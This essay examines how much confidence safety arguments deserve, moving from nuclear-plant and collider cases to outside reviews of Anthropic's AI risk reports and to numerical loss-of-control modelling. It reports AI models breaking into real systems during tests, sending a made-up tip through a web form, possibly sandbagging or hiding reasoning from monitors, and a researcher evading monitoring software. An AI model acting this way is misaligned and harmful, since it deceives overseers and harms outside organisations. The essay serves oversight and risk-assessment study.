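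Engineers can also change the design so that less depends on one claim. The software for shutting down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence justified that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulator accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it.

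### Two different lines of argument

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number, but the case he published with Steven Giddings did not depend on it. They argued that several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they could be more dangerous than those that cosmic rays would create naturally only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and known physics suggests they could not. If they could, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers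 can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails, and Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than its parts.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much a second argument can increase confidence in a claim. In their example, each argument rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its evidence leaves 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. One argument therefore gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9). Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid arguments of this kind are no more convincing than one, so no pair could give more than 90%. Confidence from two arguments then depends on the chance that both assumptions are false. It rises to 85.5% if that chance is 5%, and to 89.1% if it is 1%, as independence would imply.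 It stays at 81% if the two assumptions are always false together.

Combining different kinds of argument can give more confidence. A test and a mathematical proof with independent assumptions together gave 98.1% confidence, because a proof leaves no doubt if its assumption holds. But it is hard to believe that the assumptions are independent. Someone who discovers that the tests did not represent real use will also wonder whether the engineers wrote the right specification for the proof. Engineers can try to choose a second argument that makes up for the first one's weaknesses, but they must already know what those weaknesses are.

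*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models the same pairing in more detail. In one case, each argument alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, which is a large gain, though independent arguments would have left 1.4%. The paper also describes cases in which favourable evidence lowers confidence. In one, an imaginary expert is 99.6% sure of a system at first but only 67% sure after it passes 17,921 tests without a failure. A perfect record that long can mean that the system is excellent or that whoever judges the tests can't recognise a failure. Littlewood and Wright found these cases by computer search and do not claim that real experts reason this way. Still, a peer review that finds nothing wrong with a large model ought to raise questions about whether the reviewers can recognise faults.

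### Is the chance of a flaw just a guess?

Most of the numbers for the chemical plant are invented, and in a real case someone would have to guess them. If the chance that the model is sound could be anything from 50% to 95%, and the risk if it is flawed anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the total risk could be anything from 0.00015 to 0.05. Such a wide range is a good reason not to publish the total as if it were a measurement.

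But leaving out the second part of the formula is also a guess, because it assumes that the model is certainly sound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster, argues that risk managers usually have to work with imprecise and disputed expert probabilities. They have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

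People can also use the formula to work out what they would have to believe to accept a risk. If a regulator wants the chemical plant's total risk to be below 1 in 1,000, and the risk with a flawed model is 1 in 100, the regulator must be at least 91% sure that the model is sound. Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if there were only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a supporting argument. A physicist could answer that the real figure is far lower, and others could then examine that stated belief.

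A critic might object that this reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. This answers the pencil example, but people can still disagree about which dangers are plausible. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

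Better data would reduce the guesswork. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Strigini's group plans to analyse airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue to correct unsafe aircraft. A failure rate for aircraft claims would be a better starting point than intuition for reactors or AI, although it would not transfer directly.

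### Ranking takes less confidence than meeting a limit

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish the confidence a decision requires from the confidence an argument provides. Some uses of a risk model require much less confidence than others.

Suppose the chemical plant's owner can afford either a new relief valve or a second alarm, and the model ranks the valve higher. Assume that the ranking is right if the model is sound and no better than a coin toss if it is flawed. Before any review, the model has a 70% chance of being sound, so the valve is the better choice with a probability of 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). Even if the ranking is wrong, the owner has bought a useful valve. A regulator who requires the total risk to be below 1 in 1,000 needs much more checking. Although that limit is ten times the model's own figure, the plant meets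 it only after two independent teams have passed the model.

Many flaws in a risk model don't change how it ranks the causes of disaster. If the model underestimates the frequency of every cause tenfold, the order stays the same. Omitting a cause doesn't change the order of the others either, though the missing cause may be enough to push the total risk over the limit. Engineers can also confirm a weak point, such as a faulty valve, by inspecting it, whereas they can't inspect a cause that nobody has thought of. But a model is a bad guide to repairs if the largest danger is missing from its list, as it was at Fukushima.

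Ranking risks from different models is harder, because one model may be more trustworthy than another. Suppose a second plant's model gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 and has a 95% chance of being sound, and the risk is again 1 in 100 if the model is flawed. The second plant's total risk is about 0.0015, half the first plant's total before review, even though its stated risk is ten times higher. Comparing only the stated figures would therefore rank the two plants in the wrong order.

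Showing that a system meets a limit is also harder than showing that it does not. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that a safety case for an AI system often ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that its release poses no unacceptable risk, and that the evidence often can't support such a definite claim. A high estimate depends less on the model being sound. If the chemical plant's model had put the risk at 1 in 20, the total would exceed 1 in 1,000 even if the model had only a 10% chance of being sound. A model can therefore give a regulator good reason to refuse a licence even if it isn't good enough to justify granting one.

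## What have outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports found?

Most public information about the dangers of AI systems comes from the companies that build them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and the US government has encouraged those companies to police themselves. The fullest record of outsiders checking a developer's arguments concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes risk reports with its arguments about how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, reviewed these reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

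| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR worked from | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Agreed |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other private material, METR's own tests | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
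| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Report and private material | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment risk is low | Internal report only | Agreed, but questioned the methodology |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Private report and 11 weeks of access to internal data | Agreed, but thought the models might have passed a warning threshold |

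In every review, METR accepted the conclusion but criticised the argument for it. How much weight its agreement deserves depends on what it could see, what Anthropic let it publish and how well later evidence has supported the conclusions.

### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine routes, including poisoning the training data of future models, escaping from the company's computers and distorting decisions inside governments. Each is an intermediate event that precedes the harm, as core damage does in a nuclear accident. Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them,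 and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a review by one of its own teams and samples from its tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which were small and mostly hid details of how the company trains its models. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified.

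METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. METR mostly accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning during a complex task, but thought the model might never write down simple reasoning about a goal or about whether it was being tested. If so, Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly.

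Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model would have reason to hide its abilities. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might still do so while it waited for a better chance. METR agreed that low risk on all nine routes would mean low risk overall, but the review would not have revealed a tenth route if both organisations had overlooked it.

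An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. METR thought none of them serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion. Publishing both counts lets outsiders see that the review changed the report, which readers of the Indian Point nuclear review could not do.

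### Claude Opus 4.6 and weeks without an incident

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's public and private evidence, outside research and its own measurements, including the length of tasks the model could complete. METR reviewed both the 11 February version and the 3 March revision. It advised readers to rely on the first review because that review was based on the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

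METR disagreed most with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. This assessment tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends. METR feared that the model's recognition that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) had weakened the results, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that there was more to find. It asked Anthropic to investigate evaluation awareness and misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

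METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR therefore relied partly on a small amount of outcome data.

The value of those weeks as evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause a visible incident. Suppose that before release a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerously misaligned. If such a model would cause a visible incident in its first month 90% of the time, a month without one lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 1 in 111. The second case applies to a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances or waits for a better chance. A reviewer who has to report before release doesn't have this evidence.

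### Poor evidence for a conclusion METR accepted

Anthropic's February 2026 report also considered the danger of AI automating research and development (R&D), which could produce risky new capabilities faster than people could prepare for them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

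Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. If 16 people answered and none thought the model could do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of all staff might still think so, by the calculation used for reactors without accidents.

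More seriously, Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated R&D, but not that AI might substantially speed up AI research before then. In November METR reported that research at Anthropic had sped up, mainly because AI was helping human researchers rather than working alone. The May criticism is therefore good evidence that outside review can catch a route to risk that a developer has left out, though nobody knows how many other routes the review missed.

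METR wrote that, with only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

METR judged that Anthropic's argument was inadequate and, separately, that the risk was very low. For the second judgement, METR replaced Anthropic's argument with its own, which no one else had reviewed, and relied partly on the absence of bad news, as in the March review. Someone who read only that METR agreed would not know that the report might have been sent back under a stricter process.

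### An outsider's assessment of four developers

Reviewers who start from a developer's report tend to answer the developer's questions. METR instead wrote its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code.

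METR tested the companies' internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and examined non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It asked what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. METR stated that it had disclosed any case where a company removed information important to its conclusions.

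METR's exercise is more like the separate plant models that US nuclear regulators maintain than peer review, because METR could ask all four companies the same questions and did not have to accept any company's list of dangers. But the companies took part voluntarily, and much of the evidence came from them.

METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring software by having one of its researchers spend weeks at the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR (2026), the researcher got past the software with modest effort, but the software did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. If it had, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

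That conclusion holds only as long as models have to plan in writing, where monitors can see it. It would weaken if later models could plan more without writing anything down. METR's 2025 review had questioned whether all misaligned reasoning would appear in writing, but its doubt was about simple reasoning. Defeating a monitor takes many steps, so the two positions are compatible.

### The report of August 2026

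Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, adds that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap for eleven months.

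Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight claims. One is that models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training processes, the training these particular models received, and its tests of the finished models. It judges that each of these four makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

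Combining arguments this way is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason, but these might. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, the tests of the new models are misleading, and part of the old models' good record may be too. Anthropic lists the possibility that models are more aware of being evaluated than it believes as one of the argument's limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is hardly independent.

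METR's review of this part of the report was the most limited of the five. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

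A reviewer who has only the developer's report can check whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the facts are right or complete. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR also saw the private version of the August report and the underlying data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates" how much research had sped up, which METR could not have discovered from that version alone.

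The review also came late, appearing 16 weeks after the mid-July models it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR published the November review alongside a larger study of Anthropic's research, which METR staff carried out from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

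METR's central figure comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

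Several other figures for the speed-up were in circulation that autumn, and they measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Below 2 times | Speed of research compared with the same research without AI |
| Anthropic, September | 26% | Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 times | Growth in test scores compared with the earlier rate |
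| METR, November | 1.9 times | The same, with unreleased models included |
| Staff polls, October | 12 times | How much more productive staff felt with AI |

Anthropic's September finding and METR's figure therefore measure different things, and converting a share of work into a speed requires further assumptions. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But people still supervise the work Claude leads, which would lower the figure, and Claude also helps with the other 74%, which would raise it.

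Anthropic's August statement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said that AI had "not yet" made research twice as fast. METR estimated that progress had accelerated to 1.9 times the old rate and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the true acceleration were 3 times, the same calculation would give 2.1. METR's range therefore includes figures both below and above Anthropic's limit of two. The comparison is rough because the August statement described research some months earlier, and staff had also used AI during METR's baseline period.

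The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 agree closely, but they use the same index and the same company's data, so any fault in the index would affect both. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI took over more research tasks. It treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

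Access seems to have changed METR's mind. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Readers cannot follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. This argument is plausible for a method of speeding up research but would be less convincing for evidence about how a company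 controls its models. Outsiders cannot tell from a redacted page which kind of information was removed.

### What the intrusions of 2026 test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on three occasions, all during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, before its reviewers had read anything.

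In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic took about seven months to find out. In March, METR drew confidence from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Its statement was still accurate, since the break-in happened in a test, not in public use, and the model was running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. But the delay shows that the number of known incidents depends partly on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

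Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is a small test of the scan's detection rate. If it caught fewer than about 47% of such incidents, the chance of finding all four would be below 5%. The result applies best to similar incidents, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and Anthropic already knew about them. Claude may also overlook the kinds of misbehaviour that other Claude models are prone to.

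Outsiders and later searches have found more incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic described further unauthorised actions on real websites, including attempts to exploit flaws in servers. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) gives one example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was demonstrating how to use web pages and sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. The message was treated as spam and never reached the investigation. Anthropic said the impact of these cases was limited, and it restricted internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its controls worked.

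These events show that models sometimes take small unauthorised actions, that a test environment can fail to contain them, and that months can pass before anyone finds out. In an event tree, an analyst could use them to estimate how often a model with unintended internet access goes on to break into something. There are no observations for the later branches, from a break-in to lasting loss of control to catastrophe. The incidents therefore do not refute METR's judgement that catastrophic risk was very low, and the absence of a catastrophe in the same months is only weak evidence for it.

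How much evidence of misalignment the incidents provide is also disputed. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real system without meaning to harm anyone. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, but later retreated from that statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, according to thezvi. Even if the misconfiguration explains the incidents, they reveal a different problem with evaluation awareness from the one METR raised in March. METR worried that models would behave well because they knew they were being tested, whereas in these incidents models caused real harm in systems they had been told were simulated.

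The incidents also fit poorly with the nine routes that Anthropic and METR had considered in 2025, none of which was a break-in at an unrelated organisation during a test. The list may still be complete, since it was meant to cover routes to catastrophe. But it suggests that both organisations focused mainly on deliberate scheming by models, and less on accidents in which the developer's own mistake gives a capable model the chance to cause harm.

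Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" two weeks after its first disclosure. The two ratings cover different models, so the earlier one may have been right when Anthropic gave it. The larger problem is that neither rating is a number. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with it. Nor can anyone calculate how much the incidents should have changed the rating.

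METR is investigating the four incidents separately, under an initial eight-week agreement that Anthropic announced in September. Its November reports do not cover the incidents.

### Who chooses the reviewers?

Anthropic invited METR to do this work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free access to their models. This arrangement is better than that of the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for each rating. But METR needs access to do its work, and the companies it assesses can refuse to give it access.

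Others have questioned METR's independence because of personal ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to both organisations, cites reporting that METR grew out of a research centre led by a former colleague and housemate of Amodei. These ties are a fair reason to want additional reviewers but weak evidence that METR's verdicts were biased. In November, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published an unwelcome finding about the company.

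Shared assumptions are probably a greater risk than favouritism. METR and Anthropic employ people who have thought about the same dangers in similar ways, and METR's five verdicts are not five independent opinions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, offers another way to select a reviewer. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could request an external review but had not done so when the August report appeared.

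Control over publication has varied between reviews. In October 2026 Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review. When a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, though there is no sign that Anthropic has ever used its veto. In November Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings.

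METR also cannot make Anthropic act on its findings. In the nuclear system, a plant owner must either resolve a reviewer's finding or justify to a regulator why it remains open. A few days after METR's November report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's findings. Anthropic has a possible defence, because METR's estimate of 1.9 reflected a newer internal model, but no outside body has the authority to decide who is right. McCandlish has promised a report on the company's compliance with its own policy.

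In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced a more permanent role for outsiders. Six METR researchers are to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but found the comparison unflattering. Large banks, he said, have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate between posts and can draw on decades of practice. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that the bank did not choose.

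The 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged illustrate Krell's doubt about numbers. If six people divided them up and spent one minute on each, each person would need about 13 years of full-time work. Embedded reviewers will therefore have to sample, or rely on AI systems to read for them. If those systems are the developer's own, the reviewers may miss the same problems the systems miss. But embedded reviewers can choose where to look. For its October review of misalignment, by contrast, METR had seen only what Anthropic put in its report.

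## Can standards, model comparison and expert calibration work for loss-of-control estimates?

METR and Anthropic stated their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words such as "low" and "very low". The nuclear industry's checks work on numbers, so a reviewer can challenge one probability in an event tree and two teams can compare their totals. A few groups have started to build numerical models of AI risk, mostly of attacks by people using AI and much less of loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling discussed what such models lack. Researchers have not yet agreed which type of diagram suits which AI risk.

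### How an AI system differs from a reactor

Nuclear analysts estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that this method does not work well for modern AI systems because they do not divide neatly into parts with separate failure rates. An AI system can also find new ways to fail, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

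Unlike a pump, an AI system may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests and sees no attempt to escape. By the 3/n rule, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the system makes such an attempt in fewer than 0.6% of similar situations. If the system recognised 450 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 count, and the bound rises to 6%. If that was true of all 500, the tests give no bound. The developer usually can't tell which case applies.

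AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so a risk model goes out of date sooner. The workshop's participants generally agreed that analysts should revise a risk model not only on fixed dates but also when the evidence changes, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable system. They doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

The list of things that can go wrong is also much less developed for loss of control than for cyberattacks or nuclear accidents. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in practice. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control. Nuclear analysts also have incomplete lists, as Fukushima showed, but they can compare those lists with decades of incident reports.

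### What a standard could require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It calls for them to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define those methods, and experts have not agreed on a definition either. Two developers could therefore submit very different analyses and both claim to comply.

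The framework that Wisakanto and colleagues propose is the closest to nuclear practice. Assessors start from a taxonomy that covers an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (what its surroundings let it do, such as run code) and the parts of society it could harm. This keeps them from picking only the scenarios people talk about most. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever would make it possible. At each stage they record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

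The framework states likelihood and severity in broad bands because precise figures would need data that nobody has. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the framework's formula for likelihood as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each factor could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A range that wide cannot show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, but a single figure would hide the uncertainty. For loss of control, the chance of misuse would have to be replaced by the system's own tendency to use the capability against its developer's wishes, and there is little evidence for estimating that tendency.

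A standard could still borrow much from nuclear rules. Under the US standard, analysts may assume that a failed generator will be repaired only if data or an adequate analysis supports it, and they must allow for the time available in each accident. A similar rule could apply to the assumption that staff will catch and stop a misbehaving AI agent. Suppose a developer's risk model assumes that they succeed 95% of the time. The rule could require simulated attacks, like those that METR's researcher carried out at Anthropic, and a comparison of how long staff take with how long the agent needs. If staff stopped 36 of 40 simulated attacks within an hour but only 20 within five minutes, the model should use 90% for an hour-long attack and 50% for a five-minute one. Peer reviewers could check fairly easily whether the model follows this rule.

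No wording in a standard could guarantee that the simulated attacks resemble what a real misaligned system would do. A standard could require "an adequate analysis" of that question, but nuclear reviewers know what an adequate analysis of generator repair looks like because they have seen many, whereas nobody has seen one for an AI system that is trying to escape.

A rule that requires a systematic search for dangers has the same weakness. Reviewers could spot a category of danger that the assessors had left blank in the taxonomy, but not one missing from the taxonomy itself. Jackson and colleagues say there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

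These problems are a reason to start with a modest standard rather than wait for a complete one. Such a standard could require developers to write down every assumption and trace every number to its source. This would not depend on long experience with AI risk models, and it would give outside reviewers something specific to dispute.

### Would agreement between AI risk models mean much?

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several risk models. Different decisions need different models, and nobody knows enough to choose a single best structure. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They are right about disagreement, since differences between their estimates led the ASSURANCE teams to discover that they were using conflicting definitions.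 But similar estimates should raise confidence only if the models would not make the same mistakes.

Suppose one risk model's estimate has a 60% chance of being roughly right, and if it is, a second model has an 80% chance of giving a similar estimate. If the first estimate is wrong and the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model might still have a 10% chance of giving a similar estimate. Agreement then raises confidence in the estimate from 60% to 92%. If the models share assumptions that increase that 10% chance to 60%, agreement raises confidence only to 67%.

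Most AI risk models rely on the results of capability tests. Murray and colleagues warn that those results could be too low, either because testers did not draw out a system's full ability or because the system deliberately underperformed. They expect this to be a "massive common cause" of underestimation across all risk models, with more influence than any other input.

The people who build the models also overlap. Developers of three approaches worked together on the workshop paper: the Wisakanto framework, the method that Murray and colleagues describe, and a rival approach based on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain factors depend on one another). Cooperation helps a small field make progress, but it makes separately developed models harder to find.

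Jackson and colleagues suggest combining models by Bayesian model averaging, a method used in weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but there is no record of outcomes for checking loss-of-control models, so analysts would have to weight the models equally or by their own judgement of each one.

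Agreement on priorities is easier to achieve than agreement on figures, and may be more useful. Two models could give very different figures for expected damage and still rank the same precaution first. Jackson and colleagues consider this a good sign, and I agree when the aim is to choose between precautions. But shared mistakes can distort rankings too. If every model is built on the assumption that AI systems behave the same way in tests as in use, they will all overestimate the value of more testing.

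Analysts can also test a single model for stability. If a sensitivity test shows that a large change to an input barely changes the result, an error in that input matters less. Analysts can then calculate Shapley values, which divide the result among the inputs, and check whether the same inputs rank highest when different experts supply the numbers. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model can pass both tests and still be wrong, since neither test uses outside evidence.

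Varying inputs one at a time can also hide the effect of inputs that rise together. Suppose an AI system must complete five steps to escape, and has on average a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, it completes all five about 3% of the time. But AI abilities tend to improve together. If the system is equally likely to be good at every step (90% per step) or bad at every step (10% per step), the average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is about 30%. Most current risk models assume independence. Estimating how the inputs are correlated quickly becomes a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 pairs.

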